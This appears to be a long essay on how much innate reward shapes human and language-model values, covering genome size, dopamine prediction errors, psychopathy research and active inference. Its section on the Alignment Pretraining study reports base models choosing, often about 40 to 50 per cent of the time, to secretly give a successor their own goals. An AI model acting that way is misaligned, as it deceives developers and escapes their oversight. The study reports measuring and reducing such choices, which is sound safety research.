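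In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) write that tens of millions of mutations separate humans from chimpanzees, and that probably only a small fraction matter much for human traits. They aligned 20 complete genomes from humans and other apes and searched for places with at least 29 changes in 500 bases since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. They found 1,596 such regions, covering about 1.7 million bases, which is 0.05 per cent of the genome, or about 425 kilobytes. In laboratory tests, some of these regions increased the activity of genes in developing brain and heart cells.

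These regions changed fastest, but they aren't necessarily the most important. Many lie in DNA that mutates easily, and a single change elsewhere could have a larger effect. The older percentages of shared DNA also describe only the parts that geneticists could compare. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) explains that they had traditionally left out the most repetitive parts of ape DNA.

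Even if few of the differences matter, this measures the information needed to change a reward function, not the length of the whole function. One mutation takes about 33 bits to describe, nearly 32 for its position among 3.1 billion bases and between 1 and 2 for the new base. A change that small might strengthen a drive or connect an existing detector to an existing reward. The deer mice show that innate behaviour can differ a great deal between close relatives. Human social drives could likewise be a small modification of a long specification that we share with chimpanzees, but this is still speculation, because nobody has worked out which of the mutations affect reward.

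### What a short description leaves out

A description can also be short because it relies on something already built, as a line of Python relies on a lot of other code. A thousand lines of rules that begin "if the superior colliculus detects..." leave out the instructions for building the superior colliculus. Patel objects that a rule about spiders and a rule about love both have to connect to the innate visual system, which must itself be complicated. Marblestone accepts this and expects much of the genome's space to go to building such systems, for hearing, touch and navigation as well as vision.

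The same is true of the genome as a whole, which does nothing without a living cell. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins. The 613 numbers in the digit experiment likewise leave out the labels of the neurons, the layout of the network and the program that turns the numbers into connections. Anyone building a working copy of the human reward system would need all of this too, so the number of bits in the genome understates the work involved.

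The genome can also specify less when the environment is regular. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. As long as day length and temperature changed together, an innate rule about daylight was enough to bring the animals to their food. Climate change has disrupted that relationship, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Human drives may depend on their surroundings in a similar way. An innate interest in faces and voices can be very simple if those around an infant nearly always belong to people who look after it.

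## How much information reward delivers over a lifetime

A reward function that takes up very little of the genome can still send signals throughout a person's life. How much information it delivers depends on how often the signals arrive and how much each one can convey.

### The reward prediction error

Animals learn less from a reward itself than from the difference between the reward and what they expected. The usual formula for this difference, the reward prediction error, is

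δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation a moment ago, *s′* is the situation now, and *r* is any reward received in between. The value function *V* is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 1 and a child on the way to an ice cream shop expects a treat worth 5. If the child sees that the shop is closed, *r* is 0, *V* falls from 5 to 0, and δ is −5. If the shop is open and the ice cream is as good as expected, δ is 0 throughout. Learning changes the old estimate *V*(*s*) by a fraction of δ, so a perfectly predicted reward leaves the estimate unchanged.

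The formula comes from temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s to model how animals learn predictions. *Machine learning for neuroscience* credits the algorithm with inspiring an influential theory of dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across much of the brain.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

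The formula predicts all three results. If the juice has a value of 1, it produces an error of 1 in an untrained monkey, which expects nothing. A trained monkey expects juice once it sees the light but can't predict the light itself, so the light produces an error of 1 and the juice produces an error of 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

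The recordings show that dopamine activity resembles a prediction error, but they can't show by themselves that the brain learns from it. Schultz and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate these neurons, often choosing this over food or sex, and others in which dopamine-blocking drugs slowed learning. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed human brain-imaging studies and described a consistent set of responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to preferred cultural objects. Scans can't pick out single neurons, so the human evidence is less direct.

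### An estimate for the first twenty years

Twenty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds. If one reward signal arrives each second and carries 1 to 3 bits, the total is 4.2 × 10⁸ to 12.6 × 10⁸ bits, or about 50 to 160 megabytes. One bit can distinguish "better than expected" from "worse than expected", and 3 bits can distinguish eight levels.

Nobody has measured these inputs for a whole childhood, and the result changes in proportion to each of them:

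| Signals | Bits per signal | Independent channels | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 5 megabytes |
| One a second | 1 | 1 | 53 megabytes |
| One a second | 3 | 1 | 158 megabytes |
| Ten a second | 3 | 1 | 1.6 gigabytes |
| One a second | 3 | 100 | 16 gigabytes |

One signal a second may be too low a limit, because dopamine neurons can distinguish moments less than a second apart. Schultz and colleagues mention that the neurons responded again when the juice came half a second early or late. But most seconds of an ordinary day bring no surprise, and a signal that nearly always takes the same value carries little information. If only one second in 100 brings a surprise, a yes-or-no signal carries about 0.08 bits a second, and the total drops to about 4 megabytes.

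A single neuron could carry more information than the estimate assumes. Neurons in many species transmit about 2 bits per spike (one electrical pulse), according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). At a few spikes a second, that is roughly 10 bits a second, or about 530 megabytes over the twenty years.

The number of channels is the most uncertain input. In the monkey experiments, most dopamine neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and to a drop of juice, and very few responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. Schultz and colleagues therefore treated the signal as a scalar, a single number that conveys to the rest of the brain how much better or worse things are than expected, but not in what respect. They doubted that a scalar could be enough outside the laboratory, because an animal that can't tell which kind of reward caused the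 signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

Later work found more variety among dopamine neurons. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different neurons compare the same reward with different predictions, some high and some low, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards and not only the average. Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron signals the error for a different aspect of the animal's situation, which would make the overall signal a vector, or list of numbers. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount later rewards, as if each had its own γ.

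These findings show that the signal is richer, but we can't multiply the estimate by the number of neurons, because a thousand neurons that compare one drop of juice with a thousand expectations are still responding to the same drop. Much of the variety in their responses comes from *V*, which the animal has learned, rather than from separate innate rewards.

Some channels probably add separate innate signals. Marblestone told Patel that evolution may have built many training signals, for different areas of the brain and different stages of development. Each thought assessor in Byrnes's theory would also get its own correction. The figure of a hundred channels is made up, but one is probably too few. Even these signals would overlap, since a child who flinches is also likely to feel fear, and overlapping signals together carry less information than the total of what each carries alone.

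### Comparison with the senses

Zheng and Meister estimate that the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, mostly through the eyes. Each eye has about 6 million cone cells, and each cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, which gives 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second per eye. Over the same twenty years, 10⁹ bits a second adds up to about 53 million gigabytes. By this estimate, the senses deliver several hundred million to a billion times as much information as the reward signal.

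Much of this information never reaches the visual cortex. *The restless brain* gives figures of 10¹⁰ bits a second reaching the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and 10⁴ arriving at the main input layer of the visual cortex. If 10⁴ is the relevant figure, vision provides only about 3,000 to 10,000 times as much information as reward does.

Human behaviour has a far lower information rate still, about 10 bits a second according to Zheng and Meister. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit because the surrounding text makes it predictable, so typing comes to about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits in that time, or 12 bits a second. Other activities range from about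 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, these rates count only what changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The rates could therefore miss what people learn but don't use in the task.

Zheng and Meister doubt that such hidden learning amounts to much. They discuss experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180 degrees found in a normal environment. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general features of what we see, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning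 could bypass the limit of 10 bits a second but say that nobody has convincingly explained how.

The kitten calculation is a good reason not to equate long exposure with a lot of learning. It is less convincing as a limit on unconscious learning in general, because it describes only one change in one statistic. A child also picks up accents, faces and the layout of a neighbourhood, which can't be summed up in one range of angles.

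If people nevertheless take in only 10 bits a second, they take in about 530 megabytes over twenty years. The reward signal, at 50 to 160 megabytes, would then be between a tenth and a third as large. The learned source is larger than the reward signal under all of these estimates, but the ratio could be anything from three to a billion, depending on how much sensory input the brain can use.

Geoffrey Hinton used a related calculation to argue that the brain must learn mainly from perception (2014 online discussion, quoted in LeCun 2017, *A Path to AI*). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting every synapse from experience would take about 10⁵ constraints a second, and only the senses could provide that many. In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), Hinton made a similar point about evolution. Fitness is a single number, so natural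 selection gets little information from each life, and he guessed that evolution's main contribution was a good learning algorithm.

The argument holds only if experience has to determine each synapse separately. Zheng and Meister draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. They estimate that synapses could store about 50 terabytes, while the genome and a hundred years of learning supply at most about 5 gigabytes, so the brain has ample room to store information inefficiently. Hinton has also described the surplus of synapses as something the brain can sustain. In an interview on AIhub, he compared 100 trillion synapses with perhaps 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime, or 10,000 synapses per fixation. We can infer little from the surplus about how much a reward can influence.

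LeCun makes a similar argument by comparing intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry. His 2017 slides list a few bits per trial for reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 for supervised learning and millions for prediction, though he calls the millions "unreliable bits". LeCun (2019) kept the numbers but renamed the bulk of the cake "self-supervised learning". According to Synced (2019), DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries to show that reinforcement learning can use many reward signals. If the brain has many innate training signals, it resembles their cake more than LeCun's.

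Language models get far fewer rewards than a child does under this estimate. At one bit a second, a child would receive at least as much reward information in three hours as a model gets from 10,000 of the pass-or-fail results Ord counted in 2025.

### What a long stream can reveal about a short function

Only a limited part of the 50 to 160 megabytes of reward signals can be information about the reward function that produced them, so the total doesn't show that the function itself is large and detailed.

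Let *F* be the reward function and *R* the stream of rewards it produces over a lifetime. Let *E* be the experience, meaning everything the innate circuits respond to, including the state of the body. Assume for now that *F* and *E* together determine *R* exactly. The total information in the stream, *H*(*R*), then has two parts:

*H*(*R*) = *I*(*R*; *E*) + *I*(*R*; *F* | *E*)

*I*(*R*; *E*) is what the rewards reveal about the experience. *I*(*R*; *F* | *E*) is what they reveal about the reward function to someone who already has a complete record of the experience. Nobody can learn more about *F* than there is to know, so if *K* is the specification size,

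*I*(*R*; *F* | *E*) ≤ *H*(*F*) ≤ *K*

An animal that can taste eight flavours, each either rewarding or not, has one of 2⁸ possible reward functions, so specifying its function takes 8 bits. If four of the flavours are rewarding and the animal eats a million mouthfuls of random flavours, its reward signal carries close to a million bits. An observer who knew the flavour of every mouthful could work out the whole reward function once each flavour had appeared, and could then predict every later reward. An observer who didn't know the flavours would learn from the rewards which mouthfuls contained a rewarding one. Nearly all of the million bits are this information about the animal's food.

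If the human reward function takes a thousand lines of code, or about 50 kilobytes, it accounts for at most a thousandth of a 50-megabyte stream and about a three-thousandth of a 160-megabyte one. The rest is information about the world, such as which kitchen has biscuits and which neighbour is friendly. The child's value function stores this information, so it can grow much larger than the reward function that trained it.

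Using prediction errors instead of rewards doesn't change the limit. The brain computes the errors from rewards and a value function learned from earlier rewards and experience, so they contain no further information about *F*. Extra channels don't avoid the limit either, because *K* then has to cover the rules for all of them. A hundred channels can deliver a hundred times as much information while adding only a few lines each to the specification. Random noise in the signals adds bits, but they contain no information about the function or the world.

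The limit is loose if the reward function is long. A function that took up all 64 megabytes of constrained DNA could in principle account for every bit of the smaller estimate. The calculation therefore removes one reason for thinking that the human reward function must be large, but it can't prove that the function is small. *K* would be larger if it included the innate detectors that the reward rules rely on, such as the one for faces. Accidents of development could also add details to a person's reward circuits that the genome doesn't specify.

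### Why a few bits can have large effects

A prediction error is small in information, but it can change a great many connections at once. In the model that Schultz and colleagues describe, each connection changes according to

Δwᵢ = α Σ xᵢ(t) δ(t)

where *wᵢ* is the strength of connection *i*, *xᵢ*(*t*) is the activity of its input at time *t*, and α sets the speed of learning. The sum runs over all the moments of one trial. Every connection receives the same δ, but its own recent activity determines how much it changes. The error supplies the direction and size of the change, while experience supplies the detail about which connections to change. One number can therefore adjust millions of connections in different ways.

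Rewards also repeat. Suppose a child is a thousand times more likely to keep a toy than to share it, and each time the child shares, praise multiplies the odds of sharing by 1.01. A single reward makes no visible difference. After 1,000 rewards, the odds have risen by a factor of about 21,000, and the child now shares about 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that such a large change depends on the rewards consistently pushing in the same direction. If each reward were equally likely to raise or lower the odds, after 1,000 rewards the odds would typically have changed by a factor of only about 1.4 either way. The rule "praise for sharing" takes very few bits to write down, and changing it to "scolding for sharing" takes hardly any more, much like reversing the sign of the reward in the chess program.

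The learner's actions also determine what it experiences next. Schultz and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated creature in an arena of blue, green and red blocks, which contain different amounts of reward. The creature learns one weight for each colour. When it shifts its gaze towards a more rewarding block, its predicted reward rises, producing a positive prediction error that it can use to choose where to move. With only these three weights, it can navigate the whole arena, and its movements determine what it sees next.

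A child with a strong innate liking for company might choose a room full of people over an empty one. That choice takes one bit, but an hour in either room brings about 3.6 × 10¹² bits of sensory input, at 10⁹ bits a second. In the room full of people, the child's cortex gets an hour of practice at predicting speech, faces and jokes. As the child gets better at conversation, company may become more rewarding, which would make the same choice more likely the next day.

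If we counted bits, we would attribute almost all of this learning to perception, although the child would have had different perceptions with a different reward function. The liking for company has influenced both what the child wants and what the child knows. This influence still depends on the child's surroundings. A child who would love singing in a choir can't find one in a town where nobody sings.

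## Whether a predictive model of the world already contains values

Much of what a child learns around people is how to predict them. After a few years, the child knows what its relatives like, what annoys them and what they'll probably do next. A language model learns similar things about people from text. If this knowledge already includes values, reward has less to add than Byrnes thinks.

A predictor might contain a description of what people value, which it can use to answer questions about those values. It might also predict how people with those values will behave. Neither is the same as having the values, which means tending to act on them in many situations, even when that requires a sacrifice.

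The onlooker in Byrnes's ice cream example can describe what Ahmed wants and could predict that he'll stay in the queue if it starts to rain. To find out whether the onlooker values ice cream too, we'd have to see whether they join the queue and stay when it rains.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes compares watching Ahmed to watching water run off a cliff, a sight that doesn't make anyone want to jump. He suggests that most people find the comparison hard to accept because their reactions mix facts with feelings. They see that Ahmed looks sad and pity him, or they decide that the queue is for losers. Byrnes attributes these feelings to innate social drives.

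In Pope's example of the burning building, only acceptable plans come to mind. This makes prediction and values look less separate, but it doesn't show that prediction produced the preference for those plans, because earlier rewards could have trained that habit of thought.

### Prediction and action in people and language models

A person's brain sends commands to their muscles when they pick up a cup, and predicts sights and sounds when they watch someone else do it. Byrnes argues that these are different operations and that nothing automatically converts one into the other. In his view, people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does, although you learn just as much about skateboarding in both cases.

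A language model has no such gap. Suppose a story begins "Ahmed saw the ice cream van and", and pretraining has raised the probability of "joined" as the next word to 60 per cent. That figure is both a prediction about the text and the chance that the model will write "joined", because the model writes by drawing each word from its own predictions. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He also defends the word "hallucination" for the book titles that models invent, because a base model's output amounts to its impression of what the input looks like.

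Byrnes warns, however, that a model may generalise differently from a person, and that its training text includes fiction and raw data dumps, which are poor samples of human behaviour.

If people and models do differ in this way, a model can write kindly without any drive to be kind, whereas a person needs some motive. Reasoning from the human case would then lead us to underestimate what pretraining does to a language model. A decent person and a decent-sounding model may also have little in common apart from their behaviour, so we can't assume they'd respond alike to a new temptation.

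A model can also behave like a human without yet having a set of values. A base model will continue a letter in the manner of its apparent writer, whether saint or swindler, so its tendencies depend on the character the text implies. They become more like values when the same character appears in nearly every situation, which developers try to achieve by training the model to be an assistant.

After such training, a language model can also write something other than what it predicts. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a dirty joke. ChatGPT may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but it will often write a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. The supplement calls this "steering" and argues that training on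 prediction alone would probably produce it eventually. That may be right, but it's a forecast, not an experimental finding.

### People who know what is wrong but don't care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. If knowing what other people value doesn't make someone care about it, we would expect some people with psychopathy to know what others consider wrong and still feel little reluctance to do it.

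*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic psychiatric centre and 35 healthy men. A stress test supported the diagnosis, since the stress hormone cortisol rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopathic group.

Each man read 21 dilemmas about harming someone for some benefit and answered yes or no to the question "Would you?" In seven the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harms, and they did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). The groups also gave similar answers to direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise.

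Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it. But the study included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where harming someone would help other people, the psychopathic group was 20 to 40 per cent more willing to act. A gap between moral answers and conduct also isn't peculiar to psychopathy. About a third of the other offenders had committed murder and nearly half a sexual offence, and they too answered much like the healthy men.

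Larger samples show a small difference. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual moral judgement at 0.14, so it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Results differed widely between samples, and the average correlation in the seven unpublished ones was 0.03. Marshall and colleagues took this as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit.

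Another test asks people to separate moral rules from conventions. James Blair found in the 1990s that psychopathic offenders tended to treat hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant as equally forbidden. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a later version by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that exactly half the items belonged in each category. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted worse sorting, but scores for emotional deficits still did. Knowing the split may let an intelligent person work out the answers without any feeling for the difference.

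Answers may also depend on whether the question is about a choice ("Would you do it?") or a judgement ("Is it acceptable?"). Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, put both questions to 102 French students for each of ten dilemmas. Each extra 10 points on a scale of callous, manipulative traits raised the odds of choosing to sacrifice one person for many by about half. These traits had no significant effect on whether students called the sacrifice acceptable.

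We would expect this pattern if knowing what is right and caring about it are separate, but the effect on choice was only modestly significant (p = 0.029), and the participants were students, mostly women, rather than offenders. The finding also doesn't explain the Dutch result. Tassy and colleagues suggest that the offenders answered normally because the researchers asked them for a moral judgement, but according to the Dutch study's description of its method, the researchers asked about choice.

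Other work suggests that moral knowledge isn't quite intact in people with psychopathic traits. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that asked some American participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning alone. When the researchers asked separately about causing fear in others, psychopathic traits did affect the answers.

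This evidence is consistent with a weaker form of Byrnes's claim. People can have largely normal moral knowledge with much less than the usual concern, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites findings that moral conflicts are also less unpleasant for psychopathic people than for others. But concern probably helps people acquire some of that knowledge, because someone who has never been upset by another person's fear has one less way to learn why frightening people is wrong.

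### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, challenges the division between predicting and wanting. It proposes that the brain constantly predicts its sensations and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. A person can do this by changing their beliefs or by changing the world. If someone whose hand is empty firmly expects to feel a cup in it, reaching for the cup makes the expectation come true. On this view, even a motor command is a prediction of how the arm will feel, which the reflexes then fulfil.

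This contradicts part of what Byrnes says about action, but a distinction between oneself and others remains. My predictions can move my own arm but not Ahmed's. The theory still needs to explain why people fulfil some of their expectations about themselves but only hold expectations about everyone else.

For planning, the theory gives each plan a score *G*, and plans with lower scores are more likely:

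*G*(plan) = −Σ *q*(*o* | plan) ln *p*(*o* | *C*) − expected information gain

Here *o* is a possible observation and *q*(*o* | plan) is the probability that the agent will observe it if it follows the plan. The term *p*(*o* | *C*) expresses the agent's preferences (*C*) as a probability. An agent that prefers warmth assigns a high probability to feeling warm, as if it expected to be warm. The sum runs over all possible observations, and the last term favours plans from which the agent would learn something.

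Suppose two people predict that queuing gives a 90 per cent chance of ice cream and walking on a 10 per cent chance, and that they would learn nothing from either plan. One likes ice cream, so her *p* is 0.8 for getting it and 0.2 for going without. For her, *G* is 0.36 for queuing and 1.47 for walking on. If the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−*G*), she queues about 75 per cent of the time. The other dislikes ice cream, so his *p* is 0.2 for getting it and 0.8 for going without, and he walks on about 75 per cent of the time. They behave differently only because their preferences differ, since their predictive models are identical.

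So prediction and preference are mathematically distinct, even though both are written as probabilities. Any reward function *r* can also be written this way, by making *p*(*o* | *C*) proportional to exp(*r*(*o*)). Minimising the first part of *G* is then the same as maximising expected reward. To that extent, active inference still contains reward under another name. The real disagreement with Byrnes is about whether *p*(*o* | *C*) comes from experience or is innate.

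A predictive model can get some of its values from experience. In 2009 Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel tested a simulated agent on a standard problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They first let the agent experience an environment arranged so that the car tended to reach its goal. When they returned the agent to the ordinary environment, it acted to bring about the movements it had learned to expect, and the car climbed the hill without the agent ever receiving a reward. This is probably the best support for the idea that values can come from prediction. It resembles pretraining in that the researchers chose the experience with the goal in mind, much as developers can choose training text.

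Experience can't supply all of a person's preferences. Someone who has been hungry for years has good reason to predict more hunger, yet still looks for food. Someone with chronic pain expects to wake up in pain and takes a painkiller anyway. If preferences were only a record of past observations, both would try to keep things as they were.

Critics raise a similar objection, the "dark room" problem. An agent that wants only to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that animals like us don't expect to live in dark rooms, and that evolution has shaped what we do expect. This answers the objection by relying on innate preferences, such as those for food, warmth and new experiences, so active inference fits well with a small innate reward system. It leaves more room than Byrnes's account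 does for people to want something simply because they're used to it, such as the food they grew up with.

A base language model has no separate *p*. It draws its words directly from its predictions, *q*, so without another kind of training, the only way to change its preferences is to change what it predicts.

### What pretrained models choose

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. Ariba Khan and colleagues reported the same year that models' apparent cultural values could change with the format of the question. Both teams mostly tested chat models, which have had further training after pretraining, so their results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

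In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training text by training models from scratch on different data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most text about AI removed. A third learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AI systems behave badly. A fourth learned from ordinary text plus similar documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well. The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data for the third and fourth models.

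The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. "Matched" scenarios had invented documents written about them, roughly 2,800 for each scenario and type of behaviour, and "new" scenarios had none.

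| Pretraining text | Matched scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the models trained on ordinary text and on documents about bad AI show little overall leaning on the matched scenarios. The model trained on documents about good AI chose well more than nine times in ten, averaged over eight versions of each question that varied the wording and the order of the options. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce a consistent pattern of choices, at least for one character in one kind of test.

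The result also fits Byrnes's account of language models. The documents described what other AI systems do. A person who read them would have learned facts about AI, but the model learned what to write in the role of the AI.

The drop on new scenarios rules out simple memorisation. But another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the questions, and each had one responsible option and one tempting one, so the fourth model may have learned to recognise the responsible-sounding option. The scenarios also end after one answer, so nobody knows whether these models would act the same way over a long task. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak to test this.

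The researchers next gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The difference in pretraining text still affected the models' choices afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time on the matched scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on text about good AI. However, the further training contained no RL, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic content rather than AI systems seeking power, so it did not train strongly against these tendencies.

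A much smaller amount of text produced a similar result. In another version, the researchers added the good examples only at the end, as half of the final billion tokens. These examples amounted to about a tenth of the invented text in the main version and less than a thousandth of all the training data. After the same further training, this model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Even within pretraining, a small source can outweigh a much larger one. This weakens the argument that pretraining must determine a model's values because there is so much of it.

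A model also does not simply take on the behaviour described in its training text. After the further training, the model that had been trained on text about bad AI made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, detailed descriptions of bad behaviour can help developers train a model out of it.

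## How innate drives come to respond to learned concepts

If a person's model of the world doesn't fully determine what they want, innate rewards must somehow attach to the concepts in that model. No child is born with the concept "friend", but within a few years most children are upset when a friend moves away. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed shard theory with Pope, explained in 2022 why this is puzzling.

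He compares genes to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is during training, but the engineer can't know beforehand which connections will store the concept, so he can't write code that detects thoughts about trees and rewards them. If the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify a circuit that detects the thought of a friend either.

### The inaccessibility argument

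The argument has three premises:

1. Concepts such as "death" and "friend" form in the cortex through learning, in places that genes don't fix.
2. An innate circuit can only take its input from places that genes do fix, such as the nerves from the eyes, skin and tongue.
3. No signal in those places reliably indicates that a person is thinking about death or a friend.

So genes can't directly connect fear to the thought of death, or reward to the thought of a friend. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of gaining power, cheating on a partner or having lower status than someone else. He accepts that genes influence all of these indirectly, but at his last revision he put the chance that genes directly access several such concepts at about 3 per cent.

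Some values, such as the liking for sweetness, need only an innate cue and no concept. A crude cue can also stand in for an abstract fact. People rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with, even when they aren't related, so a shared childhood seems to serve as a cue for kinship. Fear of death may not need its own innate detector. Small children who fear pain and loud noises often have no idea that death is bad, and adults may dread it because it would end everything else they care about. But there is no simple innate cue when someone reads an email and feels hurt that a colleague thinks less of them.

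Turner supports premise 1 with the example of people blind from birth. Their brains develop a different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. The face responses that Ratan Murty and colleagues found in blind people weaken this point because they suggest that faces have a reliable location even without sight, but they don't show that concepts like friendship do.

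Premise 2 is the weakest, because a circuit could find a concept without having its location in advance. One critic of Turner's argument imagines genes that encode a few rough pictures of trees and a rule for connecting to whichever neurons respond most strongly to all of them. Turner doubts that many such schemes would work in practice. Byrnes's thought assessors follow a similar principle, but with an innate reaction in place of the pictures.

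### From a skittering insect to a sentence

Suppose a spider runs towards a girl who has never seen one. The crude detector that Marblestone described responds to small, dark, skittering things, so it would respond to a beetle too. It makes her flinch and her heart race, and the moment feels unpleasant.

Meanwhile, her cortex processes the scene in much more detail. Some neurons respond to the spider's legs, others to the kitchen, and others to her brother shouting "spider!" A thought assessor receives signals from many of these neurons, and also from the brainstem whenever she flinches. It learns to predict the brainstem signal slightly in advance, much as a reward model learns to predict human judgements.

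In a simplified version, the assessor's prediction is

*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *xᵢ* is the activity of one group of cortical neurons and *wᵢ* is the strength of its connection to the assessor. Each strength then changes by

Δ*wᵢ* = α(*y* − *p*)*xᵢ*

where *y* is 1 if she flinched and 0 if she didn't. Suppose α is 0.5 and only two groups matter, one that is active for spiders and one that is active in the kitchen. Both connections start at 0, and the first fright raises both to 0.5. An uneventful visit to the kitchen then lowers the kitchen connection to 0.25, and a spider in the garden raises the spider connection to 0.75. With more experience of this kind, the spider connection approaches 1 and the kitchen connection approaches 0.

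The rule works equally well no matter which neurons come to represent spiders, as long as the assessor receives signals from a broad enough part of the cortex.

Years later, someone tells her, "There's a spider on your back." She can't see or feel it, so the crude detector doesn't respond. But the sentence activates many of the neurons that were active when she saw spiders, and the assessor predicts a flinch. Her brainstem responds to this prediction, and she jumps.

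In Byrnes's theory, the prediction can also lead to new reward. The steering subsystem combines it with other predictions and with information about the body to produce a single signal, which he calls valence, for how good or bad the current thought is. The thought of brushing a spider off her back has a better valence than the thought of the spider being there, which is negative, so she brushes it off. She may later start shaking out her shoes before putting them on, although no innate circuit has any information about shoes.

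The steering subsystem can override the assessor's prediction and send a correction, as it might if she reaches back and finds a leaf. If it has no independent evidence, it may use the prediction as is, so *y* equals *p*, the error is zero and the assessor learns nothing. This would help explain how a fear of spiders can last for years in someone who never goes near one.

Some of these steps are well established. Animals learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock, and the amygdala is central to that learning. Words alone can have a similar effect. In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock whenever a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody received one, but the volunteers sweated more when they saw the square, and their left amygdala became more active.

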